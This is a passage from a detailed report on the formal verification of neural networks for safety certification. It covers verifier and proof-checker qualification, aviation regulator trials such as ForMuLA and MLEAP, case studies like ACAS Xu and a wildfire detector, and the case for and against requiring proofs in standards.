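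**Solvers.** Some verifiers can call commercial solvers such as Gurobi, whose source code the company cannot inspect. This may not be an obstacle at TQL-5, where the company can test the verifier and solver together as a black box. Pothon describes specific checks on external components only for TQL-1 and TQL-2. Justifying soundness is harder, because solvers calculate with rounding and small tolerances, which researchers have exploited to obtain false proofs.

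A library or driver update can change the order in which a graphics card adds numbers, and therefore the bounds a verifier computes. The company would have to record the library and driver versions and repeat its tests after an update. If it relied on PyRAT's mode that allows for rounding errors, it would have to run the verifier without a graphics card, which would make proofs slower.

**Tuning.** Competition teams can adjust their tools to each benchmark. This is harmless if every setting is sound and only the speed changes, but turning off PyRAT's rounding mode, for example, would weaken its proofs. The company should fix a list of permitted settings and disable the others, as Inria did with Alt-Ergo's features.

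None of these problems seems insurmountable for a small network at level C. At TQL-4 the task would be much larger, because the company would have to document all the verifier's functions. Tinelli considers traditional qualification infeasible for the major general-purpose solvers, which have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of optimised code.

### Qualifying a proof checker instead

If a verifier produces a proof certificate that a separate program checks, the company could qualify the checker instead of the verifier. The verifier could then change every year, use a commercial solver and run on any graphics card, because the checker would reject an invalid proof. The checker that Tinelli describes has only 3,500 lines of code.

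NASA has studied this approach for model checkers, which verify conventional software designs. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes how Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of one model checker, Kind 2, between 2014 and 2016. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) also investigated whether a company could qualify a certificate checker instead of Kind 2. In a parallel NASA project, researchers simulated qualifications of Java PathFinder, another model checker, and CodeHawk, a static analysis engine. NASA published the documents from both projects, so a company could use them as models for qualifying a neural network verifier.

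Generating and checking a certificate can each take longer than the verification itself. In Tinelli's preliminary results, Kind 2 took 56 minutes to verify the hardest problem, generating the certificate took another 93 minutes, and checking it took almost three hours. The check used Z3, itself a large solver, so this result doesn't show that a small checker could have handled the problem. Certificates for neural networks can be much larger still because of the number of branches.

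With a qualified checker, the engineers would still have to justify the 2% limit, the sensor tolerances, the reading of the ONNX file and the arithmetic on the aircraft's computer. Tinelli also lists the logic behind the proofs as a remaining assumption.

The translation into the verifier's internal form is another possible source of error. For Kind 2, Tinelli's team translated each problem with two separately written programs and proved that the results were equivalent. A similar comparison could catch a misread pooling layer if the two programs didn't share the code that reads that layer.

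### Tools in EASA's texts and ED-324

EASA's objective LM-03 covers the training environment. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants who claim credit for the training process have to qualify this environment, but that EASA prefers them to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

In certified training, a verifier's bounds influence the weights. If those bounds are wrong, training could favour weights that score well because of the error, and the same verifier might then give an invalid proof that the network is robust. An applicant could avoid this by producing the final proofs with a different verifier that shares no code with the first.

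In its 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA argued that a company may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and that otherwise the level of qualification should match the risk. The draft functional safety standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). Most verifiers use conventional algorithms, so neither text clearly applies to them, but EASA's reasoning matches the rule in DO-330.

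ED-324 raises the question of which tool criteria apply to proofs about a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that DO-178C will remain unchanged for the software that implements a network, so its three tool criteria will still apply there. But many proofs concern the model before it becomes airborne software. DO-330 leaves each domain to define its own criteria and qualification levels, so regulators and applicants will need to agree on which ones to use for these proofs.

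## Where has formal verification supplied real certification evidence?

Companies have proved properties of several realistic aircraft networks, but no aviation regulator appears to have approved a network based on such a proof. The best-documented approval so far seems to have relied on tests. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026), a keynote abstract from Collins Aerospace, still predicts that formal methods "will play a large role" in getting machine learning onto aircraft.

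### The cruise-level function

The approval concerns Recommended Cruise Level, the Collins function that suggests altitudes to pilots. A compact network performs the same task as an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is level D because the pilot makes the decision.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, operating conditions, training data and training process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment.

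None of the listed evidence is a formal proof. Collins may have run a verifier in-house, but it didn't need one at level D. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treats level D software as a black box: the company tests the software against its requirements and shows "nothing related to unintended function". *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) also argues that a network can meet the DO-178C objectives for level D because only a limited subset applies.

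Kyle Ford of Collins told a 2025 industry panel that the aim was to test the certification path itself, and that the company worked with the FAA for over a year (reported by Evans, 2025, in *Certifying the Future*). The case shows that a regulator can accept a neural network, but it is little help in predicting how regulators would assess a proof.

### ForMuLA

EASA took part in the most relevant trial of formal methods, a partnership with Collins that ended in an April 2023 report. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the partnership. The neural network in the trial estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

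The three small Collins networks in the verification competition do the same job. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- For robustness, 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must not move too far.
- For monotonicity, readings shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, and the estimate must respond in the expected direction. More vibration, for example, should not make a bearing appear to have longer to live.
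- "If-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges.

Engineers would like the first two properties to hold for all possible readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) checked them only around the points of a test data set. They combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. A case stays undecided if neither succeeds. They left to future work how closely the local results approximate the global properties.

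Most verifiers settled every competition case, but the robustness cases are narrow because they vary at most 4% of the readings. Noise in service would probably affect all the readings at once.

EASA concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in its concept paper. The closest matches in Issue 2 of that paper are LM-12 on stability and LM-13 on robustness. The project also used statistical techniques to check data quality. EASA adds that the tools need to be more scalable and applicable, especially for models with many inputs, and that the report doesn't recommend particular methods or tools.

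The regulator endorsed an approach but did not approve a product. Collins also had an interest in the outcome, since Cofer lists "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the benefits. The stakes were low too, because operators can get maintenance credit for this sort of monitoring only on tasks that don't affect safety, as *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains.

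### MLEAP

ForMuLA fed into MLEAP, a two-year EU-funded project for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis. The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP*, from May 2024, describes three aviation use cases:

- A speech-to-text system transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions. The target was a word error rate of 10%, whatever the accent, noise or speed of speech.
- A vision system looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.
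- A network reproduces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones.

The consortium rates formal methods as suitable for checking the stability of a trained model and of the inference model, but unsuitable for checking the stability of the training algorithm, which is probably too large to analyse. It also considers them poorly suited to measuring bias and variance. It describes scaling as "doable but locally". Most provable properties concern small regions, though some global verification is possible when a model has few enough inputs. This applies much more to ACAS Xu than to speech or image models.

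Most of the tools were still academic, and few could overcome the scaling problems. The consortium recommends combining formal methods with statistical and empirical ones. It reports that its experiments confirmed and extended ForMuLA's findings, and that the methods also helped on open-source cases from the space, automotive and healthcare sectors. But the suitability ratings are weaker evidence than competition results, because they are a prior assessment rather than counts of proved and undecided cases.

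Numalis had a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells Saimple, a tool based on abstract interpretation. Its chief executive, Arnault Ioualalen, co-wrote the summary and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series. The summary covers the same four families of formal method as ISO/IEC 24029-2, but this agreement is not independent support for either document. The admission that proofs are mostly local is more credible because it does not help Numalis sell Saimple.

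The summary also carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractors' opinion, so a favourable rating doesn't commit EASA to accepting a proof.

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu suits proof because its networks are small, with only five inputs, and because engineers wrote rules for its advisories. *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d'un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the networks replace existing tables, mainly to save memory. The networks' outputs can therefore also be checked against the right answers in those tables.

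The best tools settled every ACAS Xu case in the 2025 competition, but about a quarter of the answers were counterexamples. An applicant couldn't present that result as a success and would have to retrain the network, restrict its use or add a backup.

A Boeing collision avoidance network gave similarly mixed results. Cofer reports that Collins analysed it with the verifier Marabou. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away from the intruder, as intended. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In a related demonstration, monitoring software compared the network's planned route with one from a conventional backup planner and could switch to the backup. A system like this can be safe even if the network has faults, but its safety case depends heavily on the monitor and the backup.

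An applicant must also show that a counterexample could occur in service. Liu points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that counterexamples outside the operational design domain are irrelevant to certification. Engineers commonly approximate this domain with a box defined by the range of each input in the training data. If an engine's speed and fuel flow each range from 10% to 100%, the box includes full speed at 10% fuel flow, which never happens in steady running.

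Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The leading verifiers can handle the hull directly. Using it should remove many irrelevant counterexamples, but it also makes the proof depend more on the data, because the hull may leave out a rare but possible combination of readings that nobody recorded.

### Networks that imitate a known function

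The cruise-level and ACAS Xu networks are surrogates: fast or compact approximations of something that engineers already have. This makes a much stronger specification possible than local robustness. If $g$ is the original function and $\tau$ the largest acceptable error, the specification is

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins proves a limit on a neural network's error. The method divides the input space into regions and uses abstract interpretation to check the error in each one. Where a check fails, it adds data and divides the region further. Collins has used the method to verify an avionics function.

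A simplified example shows why smaller regions help. Suppose the right answer in some region lies between 300 and 304, and the tolerance is 5. If the verifier proves that the network's output stays between 299 and 305, the error cannot exceed 5 anywhere in the region. If the right answer ranges from 300 to 312, no output interval can guarantee this, because an output would have to be at least 307 and at most 305, so the region has to be split.

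When the regions cover the whole input space, the proof holds for every input the function can receive, at least in exact arithmetic, whereas EASA's statistical generalisation bounds allow exceptions. The drawback is that the number of regions grows quickly with the number of input variables.

Airbus has been interested in a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, made a formal analysis of its monotonicity, which they consider of paramount interest for safety. If a higher value of input $i$, such as the aircraft's weight, should never shorten the distance, the property is

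$$x_i \le x'_i \ \text{ and } \ x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \ne i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

A network that broke this rule might predict that a heavier aircraft needs less runway. Checking the property requires comparing two runs of the network, so it is harder than checking a limit on one output. Urban used the same example in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial at Airbus on proving such properties by abstract interpretation. Ducoffe and colleagues say that their results can support a future certification demonstration, not that they have already been used in one.

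Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lists monotonicity and local stability together as requirements for surrogates. In the slides' example, the inputs vary by 5% and each output must stay between lower and upper limits that depend on the original input. An engineer could set these limits based on what the braking system needs, instead of choosing one perturbation radius for every case.

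### Cameras and infrared sensors

Vision networks are much harder to verify, and their trials are further from certification. Kouvaros (2023) verified a network with millions of parameters. The network finds key points in images so that software can estimate an aircraft's position and orientation, as a vision-based landing system must. Most other industrial trials use small networks, and Kouvaros notes that researchers had seldom formally analysed large ones or tackled industrially relevant applications.

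*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) argues for level C certification of an airport sign detector without relying on proof. It uses two redundant networks of different designs, so that one can compensate for the other's mistakes. This technique is familiar in aviation, but an assessor would have to ask how often both networks fail on the same image, since fog or a dirty lens could easily cause both to fail.

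In a more recent trial, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified narrower properties of a real product, an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems, whose employees helped write the paper. *veriFIRE* describes the detector's networks as already deployed in the operational system. The trial targeted the second network, which receives two small infrared images, taken one after the other, and scores how likely the later one is to show a new fire.

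One property was that a stronger fire signal should not lower the score. They took a background $b$ without a fire, added a fire pattern $t$ to the second image, and multiplied the pattern by a strength $s$. The condition was

$$f(b + s\,t) \ge f(b + t) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } s_{\max}.$$

Only $s$ varies, although the network still receives a full pair of images. The verifiers solved every query in under five minutes. The condition is weaker than full monotonicity, because a score that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fell to 0.7 would satisfy it. That may be enough for safety, because if the original fire scores above the alarm threshold, all the stronger versions do too.

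The other property was that the detector should still find a fire when the sensor blurs it. Four numbers describe the blurred fire: its horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the amount of blur and the fire's intensity. Queries about this property were much harder to solve. The manufacturer's blur function was also too complex for the verifiers, so Refaeli and colleagues trained another network to imitate it. An assessor would need a limit on the error between that network and the original function.

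### A cooling tower at CERN

Some industrial control problems are closer to ACAS Xu in scale. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes earlier work that verified selected properties of a neural network controller for a cooling tower. One question was whether the controller can ever choose a fan speed in a given range. Engineers can ask a verifier to prove that it never does. They hope for a counterexample, which is an input that makes the controller choose such a speed, and they can confirm it by running the network once on that input, without having to trust the verifier.

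This work had no obvious certification route. According to Fink and colleagues, IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, doesn't consider neural networks for safety functions.

### What the successes have in common

The trials with the clearest results let only a few numbers vary, even when the network itself receives many more:

| Trial | Numbers that vary | What the property limits | Result |
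|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire detector, signal strength | 1 | Score compared with the original fire | Every query solved in under five minutes |
| Wildfire detector, blur | 4 | Score compared with the alarm threshold | Much harder to solve |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Choice of advisory | Best tools settled every case in 2025 |
| Bearing life, robustness | 2 to 16 | Change in the estimate | Most tools settled every case in 2025 |

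Whether verification succeeds depends on the size of the network and the complexity of the function in front of it, as well as the number of inputs. Few inputs are not enough on their own, since the blur queries have fewer than ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu and bearing networks are small, and both consist of simple operations that verifiers handle well.

In each case, engineers could also write down a property the network should satisfy, taking it from the designers' rules, physics or an existing algorithm. Air traffic speech and photographs of aircraft damage have no comparable source for such a property, so the MLEAP targets for them are error rates.

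Cofer proposed in 2023 that networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs could be eligible for levels up to A. The applicant would have to follow a full learning assurance process and use formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. Neither EASA's Issue 2 nor the August 2025 draft of ED-324 makes such an exception for simple networks.

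## Should standards require formal verification?

Requiring a proof for every safety-critical neural network would be premature, because verifiers can't yet handle most networks that process camera images. The case for requiring one is much stronger for small controllers whose engineers can write down what the network must never do. For other networks, it would be more useful to require developers to disclose certain details whenever they offer a proof as evidence.

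### The case for a requirement

Supporters of requiring formal verification usually start with the limits of testing. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls testing insufficient for safety-critical uses.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, looked for failures between two tests. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, two for a highway and two for an urban road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned only in clear conditions, while the other also learned in fog, at night and in low sun. They then took pairs of images from the same camera position, one clear and one in fog, for example, and blended them:

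$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

A verifier calculated how far the steering could drift from its clear-weather value, averaged along the route, over all strengths $s$. To set a limit, they worked out how far a constant steering error $\Delta$ moves the car sideways in $T$ seconds:

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $L$ is the distance between its axles. At 20 miles per hour, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car across the 67 centimetres of room on one side in 1.85 seconds.

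On the urban road, the network trained only in clear conditions drifted by 37% of this limit in full-strength low sun, but by 187% at a strength of 0.6. An engineer who checked the steering only on the full-strength images would have passed the network. However, the car had already left its lane on every lap in full-strength low sun, and Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven it at the intermediate strengths, so these results don't show that driving tests would have missed the problem.

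Proofs also leave gaps. One could not cover rain because the simulator renders it with a random element that a blend of two images can't represent. The limits of testing therefore justify using proofs alongside tests, but not in place of them.

Requiring formal verification also assumes that, for some serious failures, a low measured failure rate is not enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) instead proposes a rule based on failure rates. A regulator would publicly set a maximum failure probability and a range of disturbances, much as governments set speed limits while accepting that some accidents will still happen. RoMA, a statistical tool, would then estimate from random samples whether the system stays below the maximum. It doesn't need the network's weights, so an assessor could use it even if the supplier keeps them secret. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates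 were within 1% of the exact probabilities.

This approach works less well for very rare failures. In their example of an emergency braking system, Levy and Perl set the maximum at one in a billion and use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error. Even if no sampled image ever failed, reaching that target with 99% confidence would take

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

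images, or about 73,000 years of work at a million images per second. The procedure also samples only images that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians whom the network misses from the start.

RoMA also doesn't cover attackers, who look for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur at random. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that proofs are the way to end the cycle in which every new defence prompts a stronger attack. They consider resistance to small input changes a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. The assumption therefore seems right for catastrophic failures and deliberate attacks, but a statistical limit may be enough for less serious failures.

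Supporters can also say that verifiers already handle small networks. The steering networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and bounding one of them in one condition took a few minutes on a single graphics card. This was feasible largely because only one number varies at each camera position. Levy and Perl's limit of a few thousand neurons for formal methods is out of date, but Manino and colleagues still describe networks with more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

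The steering results were also fairly accurate. Excluding clear conditions, the verifier's verdict matched the driving tests in 10 of 12 cases. All six highway cases matched, but Ghalan and colleagues had used highway laps to choose the 1.85-second figure, so the urban road, where four of six matched, is a fairer test.

A more serious objection is that a proof about a network may not cover the network's job. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on ACAS Xu concerns single advisories, while the system is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. They analysed encounters using an approximation of the system. Where they couldn't prove safety, they refined the approximation until they found collisions in the original system too. A requirement for this kind of controller should therefore cover whole encounters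 as well as single advisories.

The remaining argument is that requiring proofs would probably give companies a reason to design networks that are easier to verify. Mangal and colleagues think that certification is useful mainly when developers build it into training, because verifying a finished network can be very slow. To make verification easier, Ghalan and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate a large one. They also made the networks wider instead of deeper, because extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times looser for the same number of neurons.

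Leaving verification until the end can be expensive, as one older software project shows. *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) describes the protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which had about 100,000 lines of code and no formal specification. The regulator decided the software needed formal verification, so engineers had to translate the specifications into a mathematical notation by hand. The analysis took about four years and cost £7 million, and the team grew to more than 80 people.

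A requirement is less certain to pay for better tools. Jones and Thomas credit much of the progress in formal methods to public research funding, such as Britain's £350 million Alvey programme in the 1980s. They also warn that many companies buy tools as a quick fix without investing in the methods behind them. A government that mainly wants better verifiers could fund them directly.

### The case that proofs create false assurance

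Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate doesn't show that the label is right, so even an image that an attacker has already altered can have one. In their extreme example, a useless classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence would be certified on every input.

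*When Certificates Fail* (2026) similarly concludes that a model that interprets signals from the nervous system can pass a certificate check and still fail at its task. It recommends reporting certificates together with attack tests and statistical checks.

The steering study shows how a summary could mislead. The verifier certified 9 of the 16 cases, but four of those were for clear conditions, where the drift is zero by definition. Ghalan and colleagues call these four certificates "vacuous". A manager who saw only the total might not realise that four of the nine provide no evidence.

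There is little direct evidence on how often assessors or users read too much into certificates. Cullen and colleagues think non-technical readers will probably overestimate them, but they don't measure this. They call for studies and cite work on differential privacy, a way of protecting personal data in statistics, where researchers have begun to examine how explanations affect people's confidence. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which introduced a certification method, also warned that "some" guarantees might lead to premature adoption. These warnings make the risk plausible but don't establish how common it is. An experiment could give two groups of assessors the same safety case, with a proof included in only one version, and compare how closely each group examines the training data.

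Cullen and colleagues also expect certificates to make developers complacent and draw effort away from other defences. They accept in principle that any improvement in security is worth having, but think the word "guarantee" makes overconfidence likely.

Conventional software offers some evidence on whether proof displaces other work. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, describes SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe. Proof removed more errors per hour of work than unit testing did. But a few problems appeared late because they involved requirements outside the formal specification, such as continuing to work when someone removes a circuit board. Amey worked for Praxis, the company that built SHOLIS, so this isn't an independent assessment. It suggests that proof can save effort if the project plan includes other checks for everything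 outside the formal model. For a neural network, those would include checking the training data and monitoring the network in use.

A tool error could also be harder to challenge when the tool reports a proof. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA led two leading verifiers to report false properties as proved. Developers can reduce this risk with proof certificates or a verified tool, such as the one in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. A standard could demand such measures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991) extended its requirements to development tools if a hazard analysis showed that the tools were safety-critical. Szász and colleagues showed that even a correct tool may prove something only about exact arithmetic.

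A requirement could also make networks less accurate, since certified training lowers accuracy considerably on photographs. Mangal and colleagues reply that there is no trade-off in theory. If inputs with different correct labels are always at least $2\epsilon$ apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust within $\epsilon$. But their result doesn't show how to train that classifier, and a manufacturer has to choose among networks it can train.

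Finally, requiring formal verification would exclude capable networks that are too large to verify. Ghalan and colleagues accept that a verifiable network must be small. Their networks only steer, at a constant speed, and the highway versions use images of 84 by 28 pixels. A driverless taxi needs a far more capable network to detect pedestrians. Excluding large networks is reasonable where no other evidence could show that they are safe enough, as in the most critical aircraft functions, but harder to defend where a company can demonstrate an acceptable failure rate by testing.

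### Precedents in older standards

Britain has tried requiring formal methods for conventional software. In April 1989, a defence minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far a planned standard, Def Stan 00-55, would make them mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft that followed in May required formal specification and verification of safety-critical software. Jones and Thomas report that several defence companies tried to have it withdrawn. Amey remembers industry representatives queuing up at a launch event to say that it couldn't work. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* calls the standard an important forum for the fears and hopes of people working on safety-critical software.

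The Ministry of Defence kept the requirement in the interim standard of 1991 and the full version of 1997. The third issue instead recommended civil standards such as DO-178. SHOLIS suggests that companies could meet the requirement at a reasonable cost, so technical difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why the ministry dropped it.

Other standards are less strict:

| Standard | Treatment of formal methods |
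|---|---|
| Def Stan 00-55 (1991 and 1997) | Required for safety-critical software |
| IEC 61508, on functional safety in general | Recommended, but not required, at the highest safety integrity level, SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262-6, on software in cars | Formal verification of software units recommended at ASIL C and D, with no recommendation at A and B |
| Common Criteria, on the security of IT products | A formally verified design required only at EAL7, the highest of seven assurance levels |

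At SIL 4, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. According to Jones and Thomas, major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods mandatory even at this level.

Common Criteria gives companies more choice, since a product needs a formally verified design only if its developer or customer wants the highest level. Its European predecessor, ITSEC, also had a demanding top level, E6. Amey reports that Praxis built a smart-card security system to E6 and had to correct only 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code under warranty.

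*The Use of Formal Methods* criticises IEC 61508 for recommending formal methods as if they were a single technique. A company could ask a summer intern to prove that its design meets its requirements and then claim to have used formal methods, even if the intern misunderstood the requirements or the engineers later changed the design. The chapter proposes requiring specific results instead, such as a demonstration that run-time errors can't cause dangerous failures. It lists 26 tasks for which mature formal methods exist, so that an assessor can ask which ones the developer has completed.

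The same criticism would apply to a clause requiring developers to "use formal methods" on a neural network. A useful requirement has to specify the property to be verified and the set of inputs for which it must hold.

A standard can require a rigorous argument without prescribing a tool. Jones and Thomas describe an IBM standard under which programmers had to explain why each loop in their code achieved its aim, but could choose how to write the explanation. A standard for neural networks could similarly require an argument that a controller never breaks a stated rule, and let the developer use a verifier, exhaustive testing of rounded inputs or another rigorous method.

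### Intermediate rules

A standard could require proofs only for networks below a stated size. Almost any such rule would cover ACAS Xu's small networks, and it would do some good because the company would have to deal with the violations that verifiers have found.

Size is a poor criterion for deciding which camera networks need proofs. A rule covering networks with up to 10,000 ReLUs would apply to only the smallest of the four steering networks, and that network's designer could avoid it by adding ReLUs. A better rule would require proofs when a network has only a few measured inputs and engineers can state what it must not do. Cofer suggested a similar criterion for allowing networks at higher assurance levels in aviation.

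Another option is to require proofs above a stated assurance level. In aviation, a rule for levels A and B would have no immediate effect, because neural networks can't yet reach those levels. It could later allow a five-input controller to qualify for them, if the proof covered whole encounters.

For a camera network, the result would depend heavily on the property. On the urban road, the steering network trained in all four conditions stayed in its lane on every lap in fog and at night, but the verifier certified neither case. The property allowed the strength of the fog to change independently at each of 133 camera positions, about 14 metres apart. A search found a pattern of fog strengths that pushed the steering past the limit, but no uniform strength did. If the standard required this proof, an assessor would have to reject the network because of fog that no driver is likely to meet.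 If the standard instead let developers choose an easier property, they might choose one that is too easy.

A standard could also accept proofs as one means among several, as ISO/IEC do. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists proofs among many kinds of evidence for aircraft systems but leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. Accepting proofs as one option suits the steering networks, where proofs and driving tests check different things. It is too lenient for ACAS Xu, because a company could skip an inexpensive check that is known to find violations.

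Companies may also be reluctant to volunteer proofs. Thomas attended a meeting at Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, where someone objected to giving the regulator formal proofs because it might then always demand them. A regulator could reduce this worry by stating in advance which kinds of system it would expect proofs for.

The most widely applicable rule would require disclosure whenever a company offers a proof. For the two examples, the main entries might be:

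| Item | ACAS Xu | Urban steering network trained in four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Region | A range for each of the five measurements, for every rule | Blends of clear and disturbed images at 133 camera positions |
| Radius or range | The limits of each interval | Strengths from 0 to 1 |
| Results | 139 proved, 47 violated | Low sun proved; fog and night violated |
| Undecided share | None | None |
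| Arithmetic | Precision and order of operations in the verifier and on the aircraft | The same details for the verifier and the car |
| Tool | Verifier, version and settings | CROWN, its version, and 16 subdivisions of the strength range |
| Not covered | Whether a series of advisories prevents a collision | Rain, other roads, and whether the clear-weather steering is correct |

The entry for the radius should also state how the developer measures distance. Cullen and colleagues warn that a certificate can create a false sense of security if an attacker uses a different distance measure.

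Disclosure would take little extra work, since developers already need most of this information to run a verifier. A company could still choose a region too small to be useful, but an assessor could see that and reject the evidence.

It is harder to decide how much of this should be public. *The Use of Formal Methods* argues that safety requirements should be public as far as possible, so that users and neighbours of a system can check them. Cullen and colleagues want to restrict access to certificates, because an attacker can use them to find where a network is vulnerable. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the properties, the overall results and what the proof leaves out, but give the results for individual inputs only to the assessor.
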